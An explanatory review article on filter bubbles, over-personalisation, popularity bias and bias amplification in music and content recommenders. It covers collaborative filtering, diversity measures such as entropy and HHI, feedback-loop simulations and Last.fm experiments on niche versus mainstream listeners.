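# Filter bubbles, over-personalisation and bias amplification in music and content recommender systems

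## How personalised recommendation works and what the terms mean

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items for a user, usually by predicting what that user will play, watch or click. Music services use recommenders to fill playlists and home screens, video services to line up the next film or clip, and social networks to order the feed. Because these predictions affect what listeners hear and which artists find an audience, people worry that recommenders narrow what each person comes across and enlarge inequalities already present in the data, such as those between famous and obscure musicians, men and women, or large and small countries. The terms used to discuss these worries, such as "filter bubble", "popularity bias" and "diversity", each have several meanings, and studies that seem to contradict one another have often measured different things.

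### From a catalogue to a list

Large services usually build a list of recommendations in three steps. The system first picks perhaps a few hundred plausible candidates from a catalogue of millions, such as songs by artists the listener already plays or songs popular in her country. A model then scores each candidate, for example by estimating the probability that the listener will play it to the end. Finally, the system orders the candidates, mostly by score, though it may also apply other rules, such as a ban on two songs in a row by one artist. Reordering a scored list to meet a further goal, such as variety, is called re-ranking, and it cannot bring back a song that the first step left out.

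The best-known scoring method is collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's taste from the behaviour of similar people. Suppose a service has four listeners and five songs, and records only whether each listener has played each song.

| | Song P | Song Q | Song R | Song S | Song T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | played | played | | | |
| Bram | played | played | played | | |
| Chidi | played | | played | played | |
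| Dora | | | | played | played |

To find songs for Ana, the system measures how similar each of the other listeners is to her. A simple measure divides the number of songs both people have played by the number that at least one of them has played. Ana and Bram share two songs out of three, which gives 0.67. Ana and Chidi share one out of four, which gives 0.25, and Ana and Dora share none. The score of a song new to Ana is the sum of these similarities over everyone who has played it. Song R gets 0.67 + 0.25 = 0.92, song S gets 0.25 and song T gets 0, so R ranks first. A popularity chart would rank R and S equally, with two listeners each, but R ranks higher for Ana because its listeners are more like her.

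Even this toy version somewhat favours popular songs, because each score is a sum over listeners and a song with many listeners has more terms. Song T's only listener has nothing in common with Ana, so it scores zero even if Ana would have loved it. If Ana now plays R, that play enters the table and changes the next round of scores. Researchers call this a feedback loop, because recommendations shape behaviour and that behaviour trains the next recommendations.

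The table holds no information about how any song sounds. Collaborative filtering therefore works as well for films as for music, but it has little data to use when a listener or a song is new, which is called the cold-start problem. Content-based filtering uses descriptions of the items instead. The early music service Last.fm compared people's listening histories, while its rival Pandora matched songs by their musical attributes. Most systems now mix the two methods, and many replace the simple sums above with neural networks. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, describes one such network that Spotify tested on podcasts in 2019. It used a person's music history and demographic details to predict which podcasts they would follow.

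### Who chose the song

Exposure means what a system shows a user, and also how much it shows a particular song or artist. Consumption is what the user then plays. The two can differ, since a listener can scroll past a varied home screen and play the same album as yesterday.

Researchers also classify use by who chose the item. In organic use the user chose it unaided, in algorithmic use an algorithm chose it, and in editorial use the platform's staff chose it. Services can often tell these apart because they log where in the app a play began. Holtz and colleagues analysed Spotify data in which each podcast stream had a "referrer" field naming the part of the app it came from. They treated streams from areas such as "Search" and "Your Library" as evidence of what people sought out organically. The "Home" screen is harder to classify because machine-learning models and human editors jointly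 order its contents. Algorithms can also influence organic use, since someone who searches for a band today may have first heard it in a recommended playlist last month.

### From the "Daily Me" to the filter bubble

In his 1995 book *Being Digital*, Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, described a newspaper tailored to one reader's interests, which he called "The Daily Me". He expected people to want it only some of the time, according to the passage in Elon University's database of predictions. On a Sunday afternoon they might prefer "The Daily Us", with more surprises, and he pictured a knob, like a volume control, for turning personalisation up or down.

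The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the same newspaper, the Daily Me, as a warning. In *Democracy and the Internet*, Sunstein (2001) listed existing personalised services, including a website offering "Me Music", and argued that perfect filtering would remove two things a democracy needs: encounters with material people have not chosen, and experiences that many citizens share. In an exchange of letters (Sunstein and Fallows, 2002), he called the Daily Me a thought experiment and wrote that many people, though not necessarily most, were using the internet to narrow their horizons.

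The readers Negroponte and Sunstein describe do their own filtering, whereas the activist Eli Pariser was concerned with filtering that companies do on people's behalf. He recounted in The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011) that he came across a Google blog post announcing personalised search for everyone, tried it with a friend, and found that their results were almost entirely different. His book of the same year, partly reprinted in Outlook Business' *Cause for Concern*, describes websites' filters as prediction engines that together create "a unique universe of information for each of us", which he named a filter bubble. He thought it was new that each person is alone in the bubble, that it is invisible, and that nobody chooses to enter it.

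### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and narrow tastes

Pariser offered anecdotes but no test for detecting a filter bubble, so researchers had to devise their own. *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (Albert, Leysen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40 empirical studies and found three recurring approaches. Some studies examine what the system shows, others what users click or play, and others how users' preferences change. These approaches can reach different conclusions about the same system. For example, a home screen may grow more repetitive while a listener who is bored with it looks elsewhere and plays a wider range of music.

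For music and video, the most useful meaning of "filter bubble" is a narrowing of a person's exposure that personalisation causes, beyond what the person's own choices would produce. To show this, a researcher needs to know what the same person, or similar people, would have come across without personalisation. Michiels, Leysen and colleagues (2022), in *What Are Filter Bubbles Really?*, proposed a definition that is easier to apply: a fall over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations, on any dimension, resulting from the choices of the parties involved in recommendation. *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025), which quotes this definition, points out that the user's own behaviour and friends' activity also contribute to bubbles.

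*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) uses a simulation to explain an earlier finding that people consume increasingly similar items over time even without recommendations. This complicates before-and-after comparisons, because a user's recommendations may narrow simply because the system is following the user. A listener who plays only baroque music and is offered only baroque music has a narrow taste, but she is in a filter bubble only if she would have come across other music without the personalisation. *Should We Worry About Filter Bubbles?* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues, 2016) makes a related distinction between self-selected personalisation, where people actively choose what they receive, and pre-selected personalisation, where an algorithm chooses without any deliberate choice by the user.

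The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a review of research on news, uses an older definition of an echo chamber: "a bounded, enclosed media space" that can magnify messages and shield them from rebuttal. This definition doesn't specify a cause. People may build an echo chamber for themselves, and a filter bubble is an echo chamber created mainly by ranking algorithms. Because an echo chamber encloses everything a person reads and watches, data from one platform cannot establish that somebody is in one. The term also fits music poorly, since playlists seldom contain claims that could be rebutted.

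However, many researchers use the two terms interchangeably. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) grouped 129 studies under the heading of echo chambers and found that results varied with the method. Computational studies and studies of how like-minded people cluster often supported the echo chamber hypothesis, while surveys and other work on people's wider media diets tended to challenge it. Several reviews are sceptical about these effects in news. In 2016, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues found little evidence to justify worry, and the Reuters Institute concluded that search engines and social media generally lead to slightly more diverse news use. These conclusions concern political viewpoints and news sources, so they leave open how recommendation affects the range of genres and artists people hear on a music service.

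Over-personalisation occurs when a system fits its recommendations so closely to a user's past behaviour that it serves them worse, for example by offering more and more of the same. Pariser also complained of this, telling The Marginalian that giving people what they think they want produces "the same stuff, over and over again". *CIRS* (2022), which proposes a recommender designed to limit such overexposure, warns that heavy emphasis on a user's dominant interest can reduce their satisfaction.

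Ranking by expected rating can narrow what a system recommends. Pariser's example was a choice between a film that a viewer will rate at four stars and a film with even odds of five stars or one. The second film averages three stars, so the system will put the first one ahead every time, and the viewer never learns whether the second would have been a favourite. Over-personalisation can occur without a filter bubble, as when a listener is bored by the recommendations but would have found nothing more varied without them. A listener inside a filter bubble may also be content with what the system recommends.

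### Popularity bias and bias amplification

On most services, a small part of the catalogue gets a large share of the plays. Researchers often divide the catalogue into superstars, a middle tail of moderately popular items, and a long tail of rarely played items. This skew can arise without a recommender, because some songs appeal to more people and some have bigger advertising budgets. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) calls this pre-existing imbalance the natural bias in the data.

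Their survey covers 123 papers and finds no single definition of popularity bias. Some papers apply the term to the skewed data, some to any list that leans towards hits, and some only to lists in which hits appear more often than their popularity warrants. Under the survey's own definition, the bias is present when a focus on popular items limits the system's value or harms somebody with a stake in it. *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (2024) gives a measurable definition, in which the bias is present when the recommended items are, on average, more popular than those the user normally picks.

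Popularity bias here means a system's tendency to recommend popular items more than users' tastes warrant. Measuring it requires comparing each user's recommendations with that user's history. Abdollahpouri and Burke (2019) did this for films in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, sorting viewers into niche, diverse and blockbuster-focused groups. They found that many algorithms produced lists extremely concentrated on popular titles, even for viewers with niche interests. A list is calibrated when its mix of genres or popularity levels matches the mix in the user's history.

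Bias amplification means that an imbalance is larger in the recommendations, or in later behaviour, than in the data the system learned from. Suppose songs by women account for 25% of the plays in the training data. The system reproduces the imbalance if it gives them 25% of its recommendations, and amplifies it if it gives them 20%.

A recommender system can show popularity bias without amplifying it. Suppose half of a platform's listeners devote 90% of their plays to hits, the other half devote 30%, and everyone listens equally often. Hits then make up 60% of the training data. If the system gives every listener a list with 60% hits, the overall share stays the same, so measuring that share shows no amplification. But the listeners who devote 30% of their plays to hits are recommended twice that share.

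Neither comparison shows what a service ought to do. Klimashevskaia and colleagues note that recommending hits is often sensible when the system knows nothing about a new user, and that a few familiar items can help people trust the rest of a list. For artists, the issue is how a service should divide exposure among them, and a rule for this, such as exposure in proportion to relevance, is a standard of exposure fairness.

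### Measuring diversity

Individual diversity is how varied one user's exposure or consumption is. Aggregate diversity describes the whole platform, either by how widely consumption spreads over items or by how much users differ from one another. Two common formulas for variety start from shares, where *sᵢ* is the fraction of plays that goes to genre *i* (or to song or artist *i*):

Shannon entropy: H = −Σ *sᵢ* ln *sᵢ*

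Herfindahl-Hirschman index: HHI = Σ *sᵢ*²

Entropy, calculated here with the natural logarithm, is zero when all plays go to one genre and rises as they spread across more genres. The HHI, which economists use to measure market concentration, is 1 when all plays go to one genre and falls as they spread.

A listener who divides her plays equally among four genres has an entropy of −4 × 0.25 × ln 0.25 = 1.386 and an HHI of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If her shares shift to 70, 10, 10 and 10%, entropy drops to 0.940 and the HHI rises to 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52. These scores are easier to read when converted to the number of equally played genres that would produce them, by raising *e* to the power of the entropy or dividing 1 by the HHI. Both conversions give 4 for the equal split. For the uneven split, entropy gives about 2.6 genres and the HHI about 1.9, because squaring the shares puts more weight on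 the dominant genre.

Individual and aggregate diversity can move in opposite directions, as an example from Holtz and colleagues shows. Four users have each played one item, A, B, C or D. A recommender then leads all four to play A and B. Assuming that each user plays A and B equally often, the formulas give:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each user's plays | 0 | 0.693 |
| HHI of each user's plays | 1 | 0.50 |
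| Entropy of all plays on the platform | 1.386 | 0.693 |
| HHI of all plays on the platform | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Every user's listening has become more varied, but listening across the platform as a whole has become less varied. A researcher could therefore conclude that the recommender had broadened or narrowed listening, depending on whether they looked only at individual users or only at the platform.

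Platform entropy also doesn't show how users differ from one another. It is 1.386 whether all four users play all four items equally or each plays a different item. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, therefore measure the differences between users directly. They place genres along a line and calculate the average position and the variance of each user's choices. Inter-user diversity is the variance of the averages across users, and intra-user diversity is the mean of the individual variances. They define the strength of the filter bubble effect as the first divided by the second. On this definition, a bubble can weaken because everyone has converged on the same hits, even if nobody's own range has widened, whereas Pariser worried about what each person misses.

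Averages over users can also be misleading. Holtz and colleagues assign zero entropy both to users who play nothing and to users who play a single category. A recommender that leads new people to start listening can therefore raise average entropy across all users while existing listeners' range shrinks.

Entropy and the HHI don't measure how similar items are, because their formulas use only the shares. A listener who splits her plays equally among death metal, black metal, thrash and doom has an entropy of 1.386, the same as one who splits them equally among metal, baroque, reggae and flamenco. The score also depends on how genres are labelled. Merging the four kinds of metal into one genre reduces the metal fan's entropy to zero, even though she plays the same songs. Holtz and colleagues, who worked with thirteen podcast categories, acknowledge that such tags are coarse and suggest also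 measuring the similarity between categories. Another remedy is to give each song a position in a numerical space, called an embedding, where similar songs are close together, and to measure how far apart a listener's songs are.

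## Models and simulations of the feedback loop

Most researchers cannot change a large platform's recommender and watch the effects for years, so they rely heavily on mathematical models and simulations to study feedback loops. A modeller specifies how users choose and how the system learns, then simulates the two together over many rounds. The modeller can also simulate the same users without recommendations, which provides the comparison needed to identify a filter bubble. However, the results are only as reliable as the modeller's assumptions about how users behave.

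### One turn of the loop

The loop has five steps. The system shows a listener some songs (exposure), she plays one (choice), and the service records the play (logging). The service then refits its model to the longer record (retraining), and the model picks the next songs to show (new exposure). *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020), a survey of over 180 papers, describes how errors enter this loop. If a listener has never played a song, she may dislike it or never have come across it, and the log of plays doesn't show which. People also click more on items near the top of a list, regardless of merit, and those clicks help keep the items there.

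Suppose two songs are equally good, but one starts with 6 plays and the other with 4. The system shows one song at a time, and listeners play whatever it shows.

If one song has 6 plays and another has 4, and the system chooses each song with a probability proportional to its past plays, the first song has a 60% chance of getting the next play. Its expected share after that play is 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6. The same holds at every later step, so its expected share stays at 60%. Individual runs vary because a few lucky early plays can change the odds for all the later ones. In about a quarter of runs, the song that started behind ends up ahead.

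If the system shows only the leader, the result is very different.

| Rule | Leader's share at start | After 10 more plays | After 90 more plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show songs in proportion to past plays | 60% | 60% (expected) | 60% (expected) |
| Show only the leader | 60% | 80% | 96% |

Under the second rule, a song with a small accidental lead ends up with nearly all the plays, and in the log it looks far better than the other song. Recording how often the system showed each song would help only partly. The leading song would have 90 new plays from 90 showings, but the other would have no new showings, so its quality would still be unknown.

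### From two songs to a market

In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) applied this kind of reasoning to whole markets. They wanted to reconcile the common belief that recommenders spread sales more widely by helping people discover new products with the common belief that recommenders only reinforce what already sells. They began with a mathematical model of path dependence, in which early sales influence recommendations and therefore later sales. For more realism, they then ran simulations that combined working recommender systems with choice models, which give the probability that a consumer picks each product.

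Fleder and Hosanagar showed that a recommender can push each person towards new products while pushing similar people towards the same ones. Individual diversity then rises while aggregate diversity falls, as in the earlier example of four users who all end up playing items A and B. Whether this concentration occurs depends on basic design choices.

*Online Monoculture and the End of the Niche* (2009), a blog post explaining the paper, responds to readers who say that Netflix has broadened their viewing. It may well have done so for them, but aggregate diversity can still fall.

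### Simulated users with fixed tastes

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) studies what happens when a system retrains on behaviour that its own recommendations have influenced. It simulates communities of 100 users whose tastes never change. Users can perceive about 98% of an item's utility to them before consuming it. Each user consumes one item per round and never repeats an item.

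Users choose the item with the highest product of perceived value and *n*^−0.8, where *n* is the item's position in the list. An item in tenth place must therefore seem more than six times as valuable as the first item to be chosen over it.

The researchers tested four standard methods: a popularity ranking, content-based filtering, filtering by what a user's social contacts consume, and matrix factorisation, a form of collaborative filtering that represents each user and item as a short list of numbers. For comparison, they also tested a random recommender and an ideal one that ranks items by their true value to the user. They paired each user with the most similar other user and measured the overlap in what the two consumed, using the same formula used to compare Ana and Bram. Similar people should have some overlap, so the researchers counted only the overlap beyond what the ideal recommender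 produced.

When Chaney and colleagues trained the systems once, the excess overlap was mild and then disappeared. When they retrained in every round, it kept growing under every method except random recommendation, without a corresponding gain in utility. Under every algorithm, users who got less utility generally overlapped more with their nearest neighbour. They suggest that people whose tastes the model captures poorly may bear more of the loss. This is a correlation, and poor modelling of a user could cause both the overlap and the loss.

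They also measured how unequally consumption was spread across items, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items are consumed equally and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all consumption. Matrix factorisation and content-based filtering made users about equally alike, but matrix factorisation concentrated consumption on fewer items. A platform's effect on artists therefore cannot be inferred from how similar its listeners have become.

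Chaney and colleagues conclude that retraining encourages people to consume a narrower range of items. But in their simulation every user consumes one new item per round under every system, so no system can reduce the number of different items a user consumes. Their overlap measure shows users converging on the same items, which is a loss of diversity between users.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, replaced invented tastes with real data from MovieLens, about a million ratings that 6,040 people gave to 3,706 films. In each of 20 rounds, an algorithm made a list of films for every user. The simulation then selected a film from the list, estimated a rating and added both to the user's profile. A film's chance of being selected fell exponentially with its rank and did not otherwise depend on the user's taste. The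 algorithms were collaborative filtering based on similar users, a matrix-factorisation method called BPR, and a list of the most popular films that the user had not yet rated.

Under all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose over the rounds, most steeply for BPR. The share of the catalogue that appeared in anyone's recommendations fell. The researchers also explain the rise in popularity algebraically. Suppose the data contain *D* ratings of films with average popularity *P*, and users add *K* ratings of recommended films whose average popularity is higher by θ. The new average is:

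P + Kθ / (D + K)

With a million ratings, 50,000 new ones and an excess of 100 ratings per film, the average rises by about 4.8 in one round. The formula shows how a lean towards hits (θ) builds up, but it takes that lean as given. Measuring the lean in music requires tests on recorded data.

Women made up 28% of the users and gave 25% of the ratings. Over the rounds, the mix of genres in their profiles moved towards the starting average for all users, which reflected mostly men's ratings. Men's profiles moved slightly away from that average, and women's profiles changed more from their starting points than men's did. Mansoury and colleagues attribute this to women being the minority in the data. Profile size may also have contributed. Women had rated an average of 144 films each and men 174, so one added film changes a woman's mix slightly more.

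These shifts are in the system's record of people's tastes, and the researchers state that the tastes themselves do not change. The simulated viewers never reject a highly ranked film because it doesn't suit them. Real viewers do, so profiles probably converge faster in the simulation than in practice.

### Whether individual diversity rises or falls

In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) varied how often users follow recommendations. They began with the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers, covering 1,561 product categories, and simulated two years of shopping, retraining the recommender every month. For each purchase, a customer picks from 20 recommendations with a probability called the adoption rate. Otherwise, the customer picks from a personal shortlist of 40% generally popular items, 40% items the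 customer often buys, and 20% unfamiliar items chosen at random.

The researchers tested seven algorithms, from a popularity chart to neural networks. As the adoption rate rose from 0 to 1, customers spread their purchases more evenly, and the average Gini coefficient of individual purchases fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the algorithm. But for most algorithms, purchases across the whole platform became more concentrated. Fleder and Hosanagar had described the same contrast between individual and overall purchases.

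The average overlap between customers rose by up to 110% under LightGCN but fell by up to 33% under NeuMF, the most accurate of the seven algorithms. With NeuMF, the platform's overall diversity also ended close to where it would have been without recommendations. Accurate prediction therefore need not make people more alike, at least in this model. Customers who bought little hardly changed under either algorithm.

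*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, extended the work to music. It simulated 366 Last.fm listeners and 9,254 artists, starting from listening records from 2006 to 2008, alongside a smaller Amazon sample. Individual consumption was again more even when users followed recommendations. This effect was much stronger for music, but the platform-wide effects were milder. On Amazon, the SpectralCF algorithm raised the platform's Gini coefficient from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, while the changes on Last.fm were small and irregular. Overlap between listeners rose by at most about 15%.

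Barlacchi and colleagues then followed each simulation over time and found that individual consumption became less even month by month at every adoption rate. They conclude that the gains in individual diversity found by comparing adoption rates are "illusory".

That conclusion seems too strong. In their model, consumption narrows over time even at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody follows a recommendation. One likely reason is the shortlist, which keeps offering people what they already consume. The simulation by Aridor and colleagues showed the same pattern. Isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing adoption rates at the same point in time, and in that comparison users who follow more recommendations generally have more even consumption.

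The measure itself is a better reason for caution, because the individual Gini coefficient covers only items that a person has already consumed. A listener who plays two artists five times each scores 0, which is perfectly even, while one who plays four artists 7, 1, 1 and 1 times scores 0.45, despite hearing twice as many artists. In the Last.fm simulations, SpectralCF improved the score mostly by redistributing plays among artists people already knew, whereas ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a person has consumed, brought new listeners to niche artists.

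### Users who leave

The simulations so far assume that everyone stays on the platform. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), two of whose authors are Amazon Music employees, models what happens when badly served listeners stop coming. The model has a majority group and a niche group with fixed and opposite preferences. A classifier guesses a visitor's group from numerical features, such as those learned from past listening. The visitor's group then visits slightly more often if the guess was correct and slightly less often if it was wrong. The classifier keeps refitting to the people who visit, much faster than people change their habits. When niche listeners visit less, the classifier has less data about them and guesses their group less accurately.

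The researchers proved that the two groups never both disappear. They also derived a threshold for the majority's share of the population, above which the system starts to drive niche listeners away. When both groups currently visit equally often, and their average features point in broadly similar directions, the formula reduces to:

threshold = n / (s + n)

Here *n* is the squared length of the niche group's average feature vector, and *s* is the inner product of the two groups' average vectors, which is larger when the groups are more alike. Both are calculated after rescaling the features to account for how widely they vary. If *s* is a quarter of *n*, the threshold is 80%. If *s* equals *n*, it is 50%. The more alike the groups are, the smaller the imbalance that pushes niche listeners out. If *s* is negative and stays negative, the system can serve both groups, and both stay.

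The threshold changes as people come and go. In one example, the groups were equal in size and the threshold began at 53.2%, so both visited more often at first. The threshold then fell to 49%, below the majority group's 50% share, and the niche group eventually stopped visiting. Early retention data would not have revealed the problem.

Shashidhar and colleagues compared the model with about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. They counted a listener as having left after 30 consecutive days without activity. Close to half of the listeners who mostly played niche items left, compared with about a quarter of those who mostly played popular ones. When they fitted the model to these data, the simulation ended with the niche group leaving. These results fit their account, but niche listeners might also leave for reasons outside the model, such as gaps in the catalogue.

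Echo chambers can also form without a recommender, when people leave communities where few others agree with them. *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (Törnberg, 2026) simulates 2,000 people, each with one of two fixed opinions, assigned at random to 20 online communities. On each turn, a person meets ten random members of their community. If the share who agree with them is at or below a low threshold, they move to another community chosen at random, without seeking out like-minded people.

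With a threshold of about 10%, the communities still separated almost completely by opinion. In an evenly mixed community, the chance that none of the ten agrees is 1 in 1,024, and the chance that at most one agrees is 11 in 1,024. Each person gets about 50 turns. If communities stayed mixed, about 5% of people would leave at least once under a rule of leaving only when nobody agrees, and about 42% would under a rule of also leaving when only one person agrees. Each departure leaves the remaining people with that opinion more isolated, so more of them leave.

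Törnberg then added personalisation by guaranteeing that some of the ten people agreed with the user. Segregation fell because people who felt less isolated stayed in mixed communities. With the 10% threshold, guaranteeing two people who agree with the user is enough to stop anyone from leaving, so this finding follows almost directly from the assumption that people judge a community by what their feed shows them.

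To test the basic mechanism, Törnberg analysed comments from 2008 to 2015 on r/MensRights, a Reddit forum. Among the users whose language was closest to the forum's average, 13.5% stopped posting for the following six months, compared with 20% of those furthest from it. Differences in topic or writing style could explain some of this gap. The model suits forums and groups better than music playlists, because listeners don't share playlists with a community they can leave.

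### Tastes that change

Tastes stay fixed in most of these models, but the economist Samsun Knight developed one in which exposure changes them. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight explains that enjoyment of a style first rises with familiarity and then falls as the style becomes stale. Low engagement with a new style may therefore mean either that the style is bad or that the listener hasn't heard enough of it yet.

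Suppose a listener's enjoyment of an unfamiliar style would be 2 out of 10 on the first play, 5 on the second and 8 on the third, while an overplayed favourite always gives her 4. A system that tries the new style once records 2 against 4 and drops it, even though three plays would have given her a total of 15, against 12 for the favourite. Knight first attributes such mistakes to short-sightedness, because platforms typically run tests for weeks or months, but tastes can take years to develop.

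The second problem arises when a platform treats engagement as a sign of fixed quality, although its own recommendations have changed people's tastes. In the model, the platform can correctly predict that listeners will quickly tire of a style but miss that its repeated recommendations are the cause. Its predictions can therefore be highly accurate even while listeners are bored. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium.

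Adding moderate error to the predictions can improve listeners' long-run welfare by giving them a rest from overplayed material and time to get used to something else. Too much error makes them worse off. Salvador (2026), in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, points out that the paper is theoretical and does not analyse subscriber behaviour. The paper does make the testable prediction that systems built for short-term engagement should produce narrower recommendations and faster boredom than human curation.

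*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) simulates a reader whose opinions shift in response to the news items that an aggregator recommends. Personalisation favours more extreme opinions, and this effect is linked to how well the system wins clicks. More randomness weakens the effect but makes the recommender less effective. In Knight's model, repetition eventually makes people lose interest, whereas in this one it can strengthen their preferences. Choosing between the models would require evidence about how real tastes respond to repeated exposure, which may differ between songs and political news.

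### How often people follow recommendations, and whether the system explores

The two-song example assumed that listeners always play what the system shows them. Suppose instead that the system always recommends the song that started with 6 plays, and that listeners follow the recommendation for a fraction *r* of plays and otherwise choose either song with equal probability. The recommended song then gets (1 + *r*)/2 of new plays on average.

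| Plays that follow the recommendation | Recommended song's share of new plays | Its overall share after 90 more plays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 20% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 75% | 73.5% |
| 80% | 90% | 87% |
| 100% | 100% | 96% |

The same recommender can shrink, preserve or enlarge the original imbalance, depending only on how often users follow its recommendations. A simulation is therefore more likely to show amplification if its users almost always follow recommendations than if they often choose for themselves.

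The reason people follow recommendations also matters. In the simulations by Chaney and colleagues, a high position makes an item more likely to be chosen, whatever its value. Aridor and colleagues instead treat a recommendation as information about how much a person would enjoy an item, so following it can lead to a better choice. Not all systems default to the most popular item, however. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) pairs a Netflix experiment with a model in which more precise recommendations move people from a popular default to the less popular title that suits them best.

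Exploration means showing items whose appeal is uncertain in order to learn about them. Suppose the system gives 80% of its showings to the leading song and chooses at random between the two songs for the other 20%, and that listeners again play everything. After 90 more plays, the leader's expected share is 87% instead of 96%, and the other song has been shown about nine times and played every time. If the system ranks songs by plays per showing, the two will tie. If it continues to rank them by total plays, the exploration does little to correct the imbalance.

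Chen and colleagues describe showing items at random as an effective way to break the loop, but say it harms users' experience and the platform's profits. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error to pursue long-term rewards, can choose more carefully when to explore, but is difficult to train and to evaluate on past data. Adding new material may not be enough. Chaney and colleagues mixed new items into the recommendations in every round, and their users still became too alike. In the team's preliminary trials, reweighting the training data to account for the influence of past recommendations increased utility and reduced homogenisation.

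## Tests of algorithms on recorded data: popularity, gender and country

Researchers measure how strongly recommenders favour hits by training algorithms on logs of what people have played and examining the resulting recommendations. Many music studies use logs from Last.fm, a site that records its members' listening. The LFM-1b dataset covers 1.1 billion plays by about 120,000 people, and its successor, LFM-2b, covers more than two billion plays.

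### Popularity lift

In a typical test, researchers hide a fifth of each person's listening history, train an algorithm on the rest and have it recommend perhaps ten new artists or songs. They judge accuracy by how well the algorithm predicts the hidden plays, and bias by comparing the recommendations with the person's history (their "profile").

Kowald, Schedl and Lex (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation*, used a measure from earlier research on films, the change in group average popularity, also known as popularity lift. An artist's popularity is the fraction of listeners in the data who have played that artist. The researchers averaged this over the artists in each person's profile, then over everyone in a group, and did the same for the recommended artists. The lift is:

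ΔGAP = (recommended average − profile average) / profile average

If the profile average is 0.10 and the recommended average is 0.25, the lift is (0.25 − 0.10) / 0.10 = 1.5, so the recommended artists are on average two and a half times as popular as those the group already plays. A lift of zero means the two averages are equal, and a negative lift means the recommended artists are less popular.

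Lift is divided by the profile average, so the same list produces a larger lift for people with obscure tastes. A recommended average of 0.25 gives a lift of 1.5 for the group above, but 4 for a group whose profile average is 0.05.

### Niche and mainstream listeners

Kowald, Schedl and Lex chose 3,000 Last.fm users: the 1,000 whose listening overlapped least with Last.fm users' in general, 1,000 near the median, and the 1,000 whose listening overlapped most. Together, these users had played 352,805 artists. The researchers compared recommendations from random selection, a popularity chart, a prediction based on average play counts, two versions of collaborative filtering based on similar users, and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF).

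All the methods except random selection and NMF recommended overly popular artists to all three groups. In the earlier research on films, recommendations had exceeded users' usual level of popularity most for niche viewers, but here the groups differed little except when the method was the popularity chart. The researchers suspect this is because the music catalogue is much larger.

Niche listeners got the least accurate predictions. NMF's average error in predicting play counts, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, was 38.5 for niche listeners, 30.6 for the middle group and 37.3 for mainstream listeners. The middle group's advantage is much larger than the gap between niche and mainstream listeners. Its members had played the most artists, about 715 each compared with about 500 in the other groups, so the amount of data per person may matter as much as taste.

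In *Support the underground*, Kowald, Muellner and colleagues (2021) compared 2,074 listeners with tastes outside the mainstream with 2,074 mainstream listeners, all with broadly similar numbers of plays. The four algorithms they tested still made errors about 4% to 7% larger for the listeners outside the mainstream.

They then sorted the less popular music by acoustic features, such as energy and the absence of vocals, and obtained four clusters typified by folk, hard rock, ambient and electronica. Listeners to the ambient cluster got significantly better recommendations than listeners to the hard rock cluster. They even did better on average than mainstream listeners, according to *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024), an overview that includes this research. The ambient group was also the most likely to play the other groups' music, and the hard rock group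 the least likely. This fits how collaborative filtering works, because a person whose history overlaps with many others' gives the system more to learn from. With only four groups, though, the pattern is suggestive at best.

*Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (2025) covers films and anime as well as music. In all three, the people least interested in popular items got the least accurate recommendations. They also had the largest popularity lift for films and anime but not for music, a difference the paper attributes to people replaying music.

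The size of the accuracy gap depends on how researchers measure it. *Exploring Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation Models and Commercial Steaming Services* (2022) used the same 3,000 Last.fm users but measured how reliably an algorithm ranks a played artist that was hidden from it above one the person never played. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The best algorithm scored almost the same for niche listeners (0.957) as for mainstream ones (0.961). However, a simple popularity chart scored 0.920, because most of the roughly 300,000 artists are so obscure that ranking the hidden artists above them is easy. The measure may therefore miss differences in the first ten recommendations, which are the ones a listener is likely to see.

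### Whether accuracy requires a lean towards hits

*Exploring Popularity Bias* also reports the lift for each algorithm. SLIM, which learns how strongly a play of one item predicts a play of another, was the most accurate of the personalised methods and had the largest lift, at 2.45. A variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that compresses a listening history and reconstructs it, had a lift of 1.98. A matrix-factorisation method was the least accurate of the three and had a lift of 1.60. For comparison, the popularity chart's lift was 6.17 and random selection's was −0.97. These results suggest that more accurate personalised methods favour hits more.

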